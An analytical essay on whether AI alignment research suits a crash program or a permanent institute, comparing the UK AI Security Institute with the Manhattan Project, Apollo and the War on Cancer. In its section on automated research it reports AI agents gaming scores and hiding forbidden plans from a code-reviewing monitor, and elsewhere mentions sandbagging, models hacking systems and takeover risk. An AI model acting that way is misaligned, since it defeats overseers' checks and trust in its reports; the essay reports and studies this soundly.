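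Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain vaccines that worked, while Hogarth's AI taskforce had to build up the government's understanding of the most advanced models. A permanent institute suited the second task better, because that understanding goes out of date whenever a company releases a new model. The Vaccine Taskforce was also a warning about handovers. In October 2022 the government divided its remaining work between two other bodies, and Bingham later criticized ministers for letting its expertise go.

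The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ho and colleagues, writing while the taskforce was still a proposal, thought it might grow into a multilateral research effort or even develop frontier AI. It instead became mainly a testing body. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that safety evaluations were central to its work, as they were for the American and Japanese institutes, although the British institute also did some basic safety research.

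In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious crime and national security instead of bias or freedom of speech. Some people feared this would push out work on misalignment, but the institute's Alignment Project began five months later.

Its budget has grown steadily. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same government budget set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will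 investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The institute's legal position has hardly changed. When it received the £240 million, it was a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers can create, rename or close a directorate without asking Parliament. This helps explain how they built the institute within seven months, but it also means a later government could dismantle it almost as quickly. ARIA took much longer to set up and is much harder to abolish.

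The institute also cannot demand to see a model. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Those agreements came under strain in September 2026, when the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In a letter that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

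Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on October 12 that testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had resumed. But he said a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, while Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. On either account, the institute had spent three years building expertise without gaining any right to use it.

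### What the Alignment Project pays for

The Alignment Project shows how a permanent institute can run something closer to a crash program. UK AISI leads it, with funding from a coalition that includes the Canadian and Australian institutes, ARIA, charities and several AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch in July 2025 that alignment research was not keeping up with AI development.

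The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. The institute funded 60 projects, about one in thirteen of the original applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Recipients could also get computing time and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

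AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the grants, which have little in common:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
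- **Rules and memory.** A team including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and information shape an AI system's behavior. One question is what changes if designers make the system forget things deliberately.
- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might be able to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on, and steer it away from misaligned ones.

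Some advocates of a crash program recommend this portfolio, but at a far higher price. The whole £27 million would cover about five months of the institute's own budget.

The source of the money is a weakness. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also in the coalition. Araujo and colleagues report that critics of the early institutes already worried that close relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Those critics have more reason to worry when an institute tests the models of a company that helps fund its grants, even if the company has no say in the results.

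It is also unclear whether the project will continue. When the institute announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* told applicants that a similar program was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A research team that had planned around the second round would have had to find money elsewhere, even though a permanent body backed the program.

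### Planning for an uncertain deadline

A program that starts fast also has to decide what to do first without knowing how much time is left. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes "anytime preparedness" in its plan for Scientist AI. The phrase resembles the computer science term "anytime algorithm", which means an algorithm that returns its best answer so far whenever the user stops it. A research program run on this principle would aim to have something usable at every stage, not just at the end.

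Bengio and colleagues want an AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals. It would first be used as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Later, the same kind of system could help researchers design superintelligent AI safely. Developers would have at least a rough guardrail if powerful agents arrived early, and researchers would have had time to build the full system if the agents arrived late.

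This is a sensible way to order the work, but not every research problem can be divided so easily. Half a mathematical proof may be useless, and a weak guardrail might encourage a developer to release an agent it would otherwise have held back.

The international AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 would be a permanent or nearly permanent research body. It would bring leading researchers and engineers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as precedents, but the two differ in their planned lifespans. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. It has no planned end and has run one accelerator project after another. Its Large Hadron Collider took nearly fourteen years from approval to first beam. ITER is a single experiment, and its members signed up for an initial 35 years. They once hoped to start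 it in 2016, but their latest schedule has research beginning in 2034.

An AI project that moved at either pace would probably miss the next several generations of models. CERN also owns the machine that physicists need, whereas an AI project would depend on companies for the most advanced models. It could train its own, but that would bring the same expense and dangers as Samuel Hammond's plan. The project seems more promising for work that doesn't need the newest models, such as theory or experiments on models that anyone can download.

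*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes much more ambitious arrangements. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan also describes how research should work during the delay.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models, including the architectures and the alignment techniques. Outside scientists could then check a company's safety claims and build on its methods. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that data centers serving customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what was going on in the others, without a single global regulator.

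In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo said that human researchers alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade. He therefore proposes that they first build AI systems that are about as good as human researchers and actually aligned, then use those systems to do most of the remaining work. He finds it plausible that a billion of them, thinking at 100 times human speed, would finish in a few years. If they needed longer, the pause could continue.

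An Effective Altruism Forum post, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes the political side of Plan A as a crude, rushed stopgap deal that grows into a mature regime. Plan A is therefore a good example of starting fast and staying permanent, except that the emergency produces rules before research. The plan is vaguer about the research. Replying to readers of *ai 2040 plan a* on the Alignment Forum, one of the plan's authors conceded that making AI systems competent at philosophy may be very difficult, and answered largely that many people would have years of access to roughly human-level systems and would "hopefully" make progress.

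Plan A's openness also has the usual drawback of publication, since better training methods would reach anyone outside the agreement with enough computers. Kokotajlo does not expect the problem to be solved in time, and he and his coauthors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

### Which handovers worked

The table compares the handovers. In several cases the emergency body stopped being a separate organization, but that mattered less than what its successor received and whether the successor had a reason to use it.

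| Emergency body | Successor | Gap | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Atomic Energy Commission (1947) | About 16 months after the war | A monopoly on bomb material from the start |
| Malaria Control in War Areas | Communicable Disease Center (1946) | None | Very few; quarantine duties followed in 1967 |
| OSRD | Mainly the Navy's research office, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (1946–1950) | Up to five years | Power to fund research |
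| Vaccine Taskforce | Two British government bodies (2022) | None | No special powers from the taskforce |
| Foundation Model Taskforce | AI Safety Institute (2023) | None | None of its own by late October 2026 |

The AEC and the CDC both inherited working facilities and teams, and both had urgent work from the start. Los Alamos had bombs to design, and the Atlanta staff still had to finish eliminating malaria. The AI Safety Institute had both advantages, since the AI taskforce's researchers carried on testing models. The Vaccine Taskforce's successors had less urgent work, because Britain had plenty of vaccine by late 2022.

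A gap between an emergency program and its successor does not always ruin the handover, as the AEC shows, but it is dangerous when the staff have other offers, and alignment researchers have better offers than most. A government that wants a lasting alignment body would do well to choose the successor while the emergency program is still busy, and to give the successor a continuing job, such as testing each new model, that does not depend on whether the emergency program succeeds.

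### Does legal authority come later?

These cases give little reason to expect that a useful body will gradually acquire the powers it needs. The AEC received extensive powers at once, but Congress wrote the law creating it within a year of Hiroshima, when the effects of the technology were obvious. The CDC became responsible for quarantine 21 years after its founding, by absorbing another office, and still depends on the states for most of its data.

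Britain is so far somewhere in between. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but it did not do so. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, as saying that the plans Narayan set out in October 2026 also contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

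Later that month, however, the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament had not yet passed it, and the government would not have to give these powers to the institute.

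The timing suggests that alarm did more than the institute's three years of good work. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The AEC's powers also followed a shock, so a fast start may help mainly by having trained people and a draft law ready for the next shock. Britain had the people in October 2026. But having a respected voluntary institute may also have made it easier for ministers to put off the law, and one country's history can't settle which effect was larger.

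Even a British law would have limits that the AEC's did not. The AEC owned the laboratories it supervised, while Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Britain could fine a foreign company or shut it out of the British market, but if the US government told an American company to keep its newest model in the United States, the company would probably obey.

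## Whether concentrated effort can speed alignment up

A crash program is worth its extra cost only if money and authority can speed up the work. The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that this is sometimes possible. But the managers of both programs knew roughly how to reach the goal, and the government was the only customer. Programs without those advantages have spent heavily and still missed their targets.

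### How the Manhattan Project and Apollo bought time

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report by Deborah Stine, compares Manhattan and Apollo with federal energy research. The table gives her figures for duration and cost, with costs adjusted to roughly 2026 prices, and workforce estimates from other histories.

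| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942–1946 (5 fiscal years) | 1960–1973 (14 fiscal years) |
| Total cost | About $33 billion | About $150 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Peak share of US output | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Peak workforce | About 125,000, two-thirds of them in construction | About 400,000, mostly at contractors |
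| Parallel routes | Two bomb fuels and three ways of enriching uranium | Three flight plans on paper, one in practice |
| Test of success | A plutonium bomb exploded in July 1945 | Astronauts landed on the moon and returned in July 1969 |

Samuel Hammond's lower figure of $24 billion for the Manhattan Project probably uses older prices. The figure of 0.4 percent of US output applies only to each program's most expensive year, so Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year is what a peak year would cost. Apollo cost about $10 billion in an average year, adjusted only for inflation.

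Both programs saved time by taking expensive risks. Nobody knew in 1942 whether uranium or plutonium would be ready first, so the Army built plants for both. It tried three methods of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge and started building one of the enrichment plants before anyone had a working version of its most important part. By 1945 engineers had each plant feeding the next, because no single plant produced enough.

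The plutonium route nearly failed in 1944, when scientists at Los Alamos realized that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. That August the laboratory reorganized around a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and it tested the bomb eleven months later. This is good evidence that a concentrated effort can solve an unexpected research problem quickly. But the researchers knew they needed an even squeeze and could measure how close each attempt came.

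Apollo's managers compared three ways of getting to the moon and chose one in 1962, so they relied less on parallel routes. They saved time on testing instead. Engineers had planned to test the Saturn V rocket one stage at a time, but NASA decided to fly all the stages together from the first launch, which succeeded in November 1967. Haste also contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967 that killed three astronauts, and NASA did not fly a crew for the next 21 months.

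Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to making bomb fuel rather than to research. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* puts the share for Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the fuel, at about 80 percent. Los Alamos, the center of the scientific work, received 4 percent, or about $1.3 billion in today's money. Proposals that cite the whole budget therefore compare alignment research with a construction program. The Los Alamos figure is a better guide to what the research alone might cost, though it is still dozens of times the £27 million that the UK's Alignment Project has awarded or raised.

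The project was also late and far over budget compared with its first estimate. Stine's report gives that estimate as about $148 million through 1944. The final cost was $2.2 billion through 1946, about fifteen times as much. The War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding. An alignment program that published its work, as many proponents want, would have to defend such an overrun in public.

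Whether the bomb was ready in time depends on the deadline. In the comments on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, one reader argued that the scientists had wanted a bomb before the war in Europe ended and so had failed. Another replied that the goal was to have it before an enemy did. An alignment program that finished two months after dangerous systems arrived might do little good.

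Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program that began in May 2020, also paid for several routes at once. It backed six COVID-19 vaccines, two for each of three technologies, and bought doses before anyone knew which would work. Regulators authorized the first vaccine less than seven months after the program began, and the cost reached about $18 billion. Researchers had a head start because they had studied related coronaviruses and knew which protein to target. With more money, companies could enroll more volunteers and reach an answer sooner, but they could not shorten the wait for the roughly two months of safety data that regulators wanted after the final dose. The program missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, when companies had released about 64 million.

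### The War on Cancer had money but no known route

In January 1971 President Nixon called for the same concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken men to the moon. Campaigners hoped for a cure by the 1976 bicentennial. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years. The institute's director could also now send a budget request straight to the president.

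There was no cure for cancer by 1976, and the age-adjusted death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke, with help from earlier detection and better treatment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman had warned that an all-out effort in the early 1970s would be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

The large budget did produce knowledge, but nobody could say in advance what it would be or when it would come. The institute spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer, and most cancers turned out to have other causes. But research on animal tumor viruses led Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus to discover in 1976 that healthy cells contain genes that can make them cancerous. Drugs that target the products of such genes reached patients decades later. Doctors also learned to cure most cases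 of a few cancers, such as testicular cancer, within about ten years of the act.

Bomb-builders in 1942 were in a much better position. One commenter on the forum post reduced their uncertainty to two numbers: how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and how fast a plant could produce it. Dividing the first by the second gave the time required. The estimates at first varied by a factor of ten, but experiments could narrow them. Alignment researchers have no comparable pair of numbers. Physicists also understood the uranium bomb so well that the Army dropped it on Hiroshima without testing the design.

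The post itself expressed doubt that 40 of the best AI scientists, with unlimited funding, could solve alignment in a few years from what was known at the time. It proposed starting with research that narrows down the possible approaches and makes the danger clearer, so that a later large project would have a plan and a team that agreed on the problem.

### One customer or many

Even a program with a known route to its goal can fail if people don't use what it produces. David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin made this argument about climate change in *Research Policy* in 2010. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes them as saying that those two programs met "the needs of a single, government 'customer'". Cleaner energy, by contrast, requires individuals and firms to adopt many different technologies.

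The Christian Science Monitor's *An Apollo program for US energy?* makes a similar point by asking when anyone last had to choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to the moon. Unlike solar panels, which had to compete with coal, moon rockets had no cheaper rival.

The federal energy technology program of the 1970s is a useful test of concentrated effort because its annual budget briefly matched Apollo's. According to Stine, both programs averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the energy program from 1975 to 1980 and Apollo over more than twice as long. But the energy program had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheaper energy, cleaner energy and a wider choice of sources. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and demand for alternatives fell with them. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created to back projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986.

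Alignment falls somewhere between the moon landing and clean energy. Its customers are the frontier developers, who are few enough that a government could talk to all of them, whereas clean energy can require persuading millions of households to replace their heating. But the developers compete with each other, so a method that slowed models down would probably spread only if a government required it. Stine notes that some energy experts also consider regulation and economic incentives more important than new technology. The requirement would have to last, because the number of customers would grow as more companies learned to build powerful models.

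The lack of a known route is a bigger problem. Alignment resembles Apollo only where researchers can measure the failure they want to eliminate, such as a model's tendency to cheat on a coding test. For systems whose work people cannot check, alignment looks much more like cancer research in 1971. The people running a crash program could reasonably promise progress by a deadline on measurable failures, but only a determined search for solutions to the rest.

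### Why more staff may not help

Some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose an alignment effort would take ten years with its present staff, and 30 percent of that work has to be done in sequence. Those steps would take three years however many people the program hired. Ten times the staff could finish the other seven years' work in 0.7 years, for a total of 3.7 years. With a hundred times the staff, the total would still be almost 3.1 years.

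If a share *s* of a ten-year effort is sequential and the staff grows by a factor of *n*, the effort takes 10 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) years. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to processors in 1967. The table shows how strongly the duration depends on *s*.

| Share of work in sequence | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | Shortest possible time |
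|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 30 percent | 6.5 years | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 60 percent | 8 years | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 90 percent | 9.5 years | 9.1 years | 9 years |

The real times would be longer, because the formula assumes that new people need no training and never have to coordinate. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, warned in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950.

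Nobody has measured *s* for alignment. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether the field needs 10 to 30 years of serial research that can't be parallelized. If it does, a three-year crash program would fail however well funded it was. The worry is most plausible for conceptual work, because someone has to work out the right question before many people can help answer it. Some experiments also have to wait for the next generation of models.

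A program can skip part of the sequence by guessing. The Army did this when it built factories for both bomb fuels, and Judd Rosenblatt's proposal to fund many unconventional approaches at once would do the same for alignment. Guessing works if the right answer is among the guesses and researchers can recognize it. Los Alamos met both conditions. The cancer institute's search for human viruses favored a guess that was mostly wrong.

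### Can AI do the research?

AI labor could change these calculations in two ways. It could cheaply add a huge number of researchers, which would shorten only the parallel work. AI systems can also work faster than people, so they might shorten the sequential work too, if they are good enough at it.

The most encouraging experiment on alignment is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix one fault at a time in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and they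 could not copy good behavior from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had not been trying to pass. The improvements held when researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

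For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between agents and people as a direct contest, with good reason. Each person had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents could. The agents' reported score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it included some luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Alignment researchers at frontier developers might also have done better than the volunteers. The experiment shows that agents can search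 quickly through methods when they can see how each one scores, but not that they are better researchers than people.

The agents also tended to have the same ideas. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from the existing literature. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to run thousands of copies as independent attempts. If they all miss the same things, the thousandth copy adds much less than a person with a different idea.

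Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 research attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. None of the cheating attempts produced a winning method, but the researchers warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the tests.

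In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This setup is closer to what automated alignment would have to do, since a weaker system was improving a stronger one. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten known faults.

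#### Engineering without judgment

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a harder kind of task and got a much worse result. They gave an agent running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

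The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with directions similar to the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and both finished with more than half their money unspent. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in almost all the same ways.

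Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, helped run the study, while Chen's team worked with Anthropic, which sells the model the team tested. But both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. The agents did well when a program could score each attempt and badly when they had to judge an idea's quality themselves.

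Alignment research divides into parallel and sequential parts in roughly that way. In mid-2026, AI labor could shorten the seven years in the example but not much of the three. That limit may not last. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in November that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than people had in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Mathematics requires long chains of original reasoning, so if he is even roughly right, AI can already speed up some sequential work. But much alignment research has no equivalent to checking a mathematical proof.

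*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was aligned. More AI labor would not fix this, and could make it worse by producing more results than anyone has time to check.

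#### AI speeds up the deadline too

Automated research helps a crash program only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on November 5, 2026 that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

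Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but Amdahl's law predicts a gap between individual and company speed. If half of a company's work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the company moves only about 1.8 times as fast.

Chen and colleagues warn that AI may speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some dangerous behavior may appear only after a model has worked for days. Capabilities research gets quicker feedback. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research but made alignment research only 50 percent faster, alignment research would finish sooner than it would without AI but fall further behind capabilities.

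### How much time is left

Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning in the Hinton Lectures. He helped invent the method that developers use to train chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at CAISI, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the transcript he published with Wiblin, he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and some risk within six to twelve months. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He thinks the chance would be about even if companies built AI as fast as possible, but hopes it will be much lower because they won't.

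He also says that no model or historical comparison can produce such a number, and his own estimates have changed. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he put the one-year risk closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He based this partly on the METR report, which also surprised other forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

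ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a September 12 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a call to slow down so that safety measures can catch up. He asked for an extra year or two. His proposals included outside evaluators working within the companies, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a path to shared standards. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls these a strong baseline that a single company can't deliver alone.

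In the example above, once a program has ten times its original staff, hiring more people can save at most another 0.7 years. An extra year before the deadline helps more than that, provided the researchers use it.

Most experts expect to have far longer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could be dangerous well before it met that demanding standard, so the date is not a direct answer to Christiano. The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the METR report, and the institute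 has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even so, experts have often expected AI breakthroughs too early, and Christiano admits that his figures are personal judgments.

If he is right about the next year, no new organization can finish the work in time. A government would do better to slow development, as he recommends, and to give money and authority to groups that already have staff, such as UK AISI. A crash program becomes reasonable if three years remain. The program in the example would take 3.7 years and miss that deadline by about eight months, but it would finish in time with Amodei's extra year. If the experts' median of 2050 is right, a standing institution could complete the same ten-year effort in the 2030s without emergency hiring, while spending much less in any one year.

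A funder who cannot tell which forecast is right should still start with the sequential work. It takes the same three years whether it starts now or after a crisis, and a large budget later cannot make up for the delay. It also needs relatively few people at first. A government could fund it now through an existing institute and postpone mass hiring until researchers have a plan that many people can help carry out.

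## Whether alignment can be finished, and the risk of declaring victory early

The ten-year research effort in the example above ends by assumption. In practice, ministers, funders or the researchers themselves would have to decide that the work was done. Deciding too early would break up the team while the danger remained, and never deciding might leave the public paying for an organization it no longer needed.

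### What a solution would be

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines solving the problem as meeting four conditions. People must avoid what he calls a loss of control, which is essentially the AI takeover that Paul Christiano warns about. They must also build superintelligent AI agents, become able to get those agents' best work out of them safely, and gain access to the main benefits, such as cures for diseases.

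People could also escape disaster without a solution. They would *avoid* the problem if they never built such agents, and *handle* it if they built them but could use them safely only for limited tasks such as mathematics. Carlsmith would accept either outcome if necessary, even if it meant giving up some benefits. So governments that agreed not to build superintelligence could in principle close an alignment program, though somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

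Carlsmith sets aside five other standards, most of them much stricter. The last column of the table shows when anyone could first confirm that people had met each standard. That column is not from his essay.

| Standard | What it requires | When anyone could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety | No loss of control for roughly the first few decades of superintelligence | After those decades |
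| Safety at all scales | The ability to go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build | Only by building it |
| Fully competitive safety | The ability to do so while keeping up with extremely reckless competitors | Only by building it during a race |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever | Never |
| Complete alignment | AI that fully shares the values people would hold after unlimited reflection | Never, because nobody can complete the reflection |

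Carlsmith thinks that people who discuss alignment have tried too hard to settle the whole future in advance. Safe superintelligent helpers would be better than today's researchers at making the next generation of AI safe, and if they couldn't do it, they could at least say so. He therefore treats getting their help as the goal and sets later problems aside for now.

This goal is more realistic than permanent safety, and it avoids the objection that a once-and-for-all solution is a category mistake. But meeting it is a poor reason to close an organization. Carlsmith points out that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI was already loose, or while more reckless developers held most of the power. A program that closed as soon as it met his definition might close during an emergency.

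### Finish lines that people can see

The first atomic bomb test and the first Moon landing were both single events that nothing discovered later could undo.

The end of smallpox was harder to confirm because it required showing that no cases remained. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch the disease naturally, in October 1977. Before declaring eradication, the World Health Organization (WHO) required each affected country to go at least two years without a case while searching thoroughly enough to have found one. Health workers showed villagers pictures of the rash and offered rewards for reports, and laboratories tested suspicious samples. Outside experts then reviewed the evidence. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states accepted the result the following May.

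The search was necessary because a lack of reports had misled officials before. When health workers in northern India began searching house to house in October 1973, they found thousands of unreported cases.

Smallpox suited this kind of proof unusually well. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and no animal carried the virus. If healthy people had been able to carry and spread it for years, two years without a case would have been much weaker evidence that it was gone. Ending natural transmission still left some permanent work, because laboratories kept the virus. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a university laboratory. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus, and WHO still inspects them.

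Carlsmith's definition requires some things to happen and others not to. People could see that somebody had built a superintelligent system, and whether its drug designs worked. It would be harder to know whether they were getting its best work, because a system that deliberately holds back looks just like a less capable one. Safety means no loss of control, much as eradicating smallpox meant no more cases. Carlsmith expects most losses of control to be flagrant, so people would probably notice one, but too late for the knowledge to be of much use. Until then, a year without an obvious loss of control would be little evidence that the system was safe.

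### How malaria came back

WHO also tried to eradicate malaria, but failed. Its Global Malaria Eradication Programme ran from 1955 to 1969 and relied mainly on spraying the insides of houses with DDT. After an intensive "attack" phase, a country moved to "consolidation", in which it stopped spraying and depended on surveillance to catch the remaining cases. Many countries got rid of malaria this way. But the program barely reached most of tropical Africa, and in 1969 WHO's member states accepted that worldwide eradication was not yet achievable.

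Sri Lanka nearly eliminated malaria. It had 2.8 million cases in 1946 and only 17 in 1963, 11 of them in people infected abroad. The country stopped spraying in 1964, when its surveillance was weak and many people were moving to mine and farm. By 1969 it had 538,000 cases.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, tried to find every documented case of this kind. They searched medical databases for reports in English, French or Spanish and screened 927 records. They counted a case as a resurgence if malaria had fallen because of control measures and then risen for more than one year or season. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers independently sorted the causes suggested in the reports, and many resurgences had more than one suggested cause.

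| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker control program | 68 | 91 percent |
| Better conditions for transmission, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 | 59 percent |
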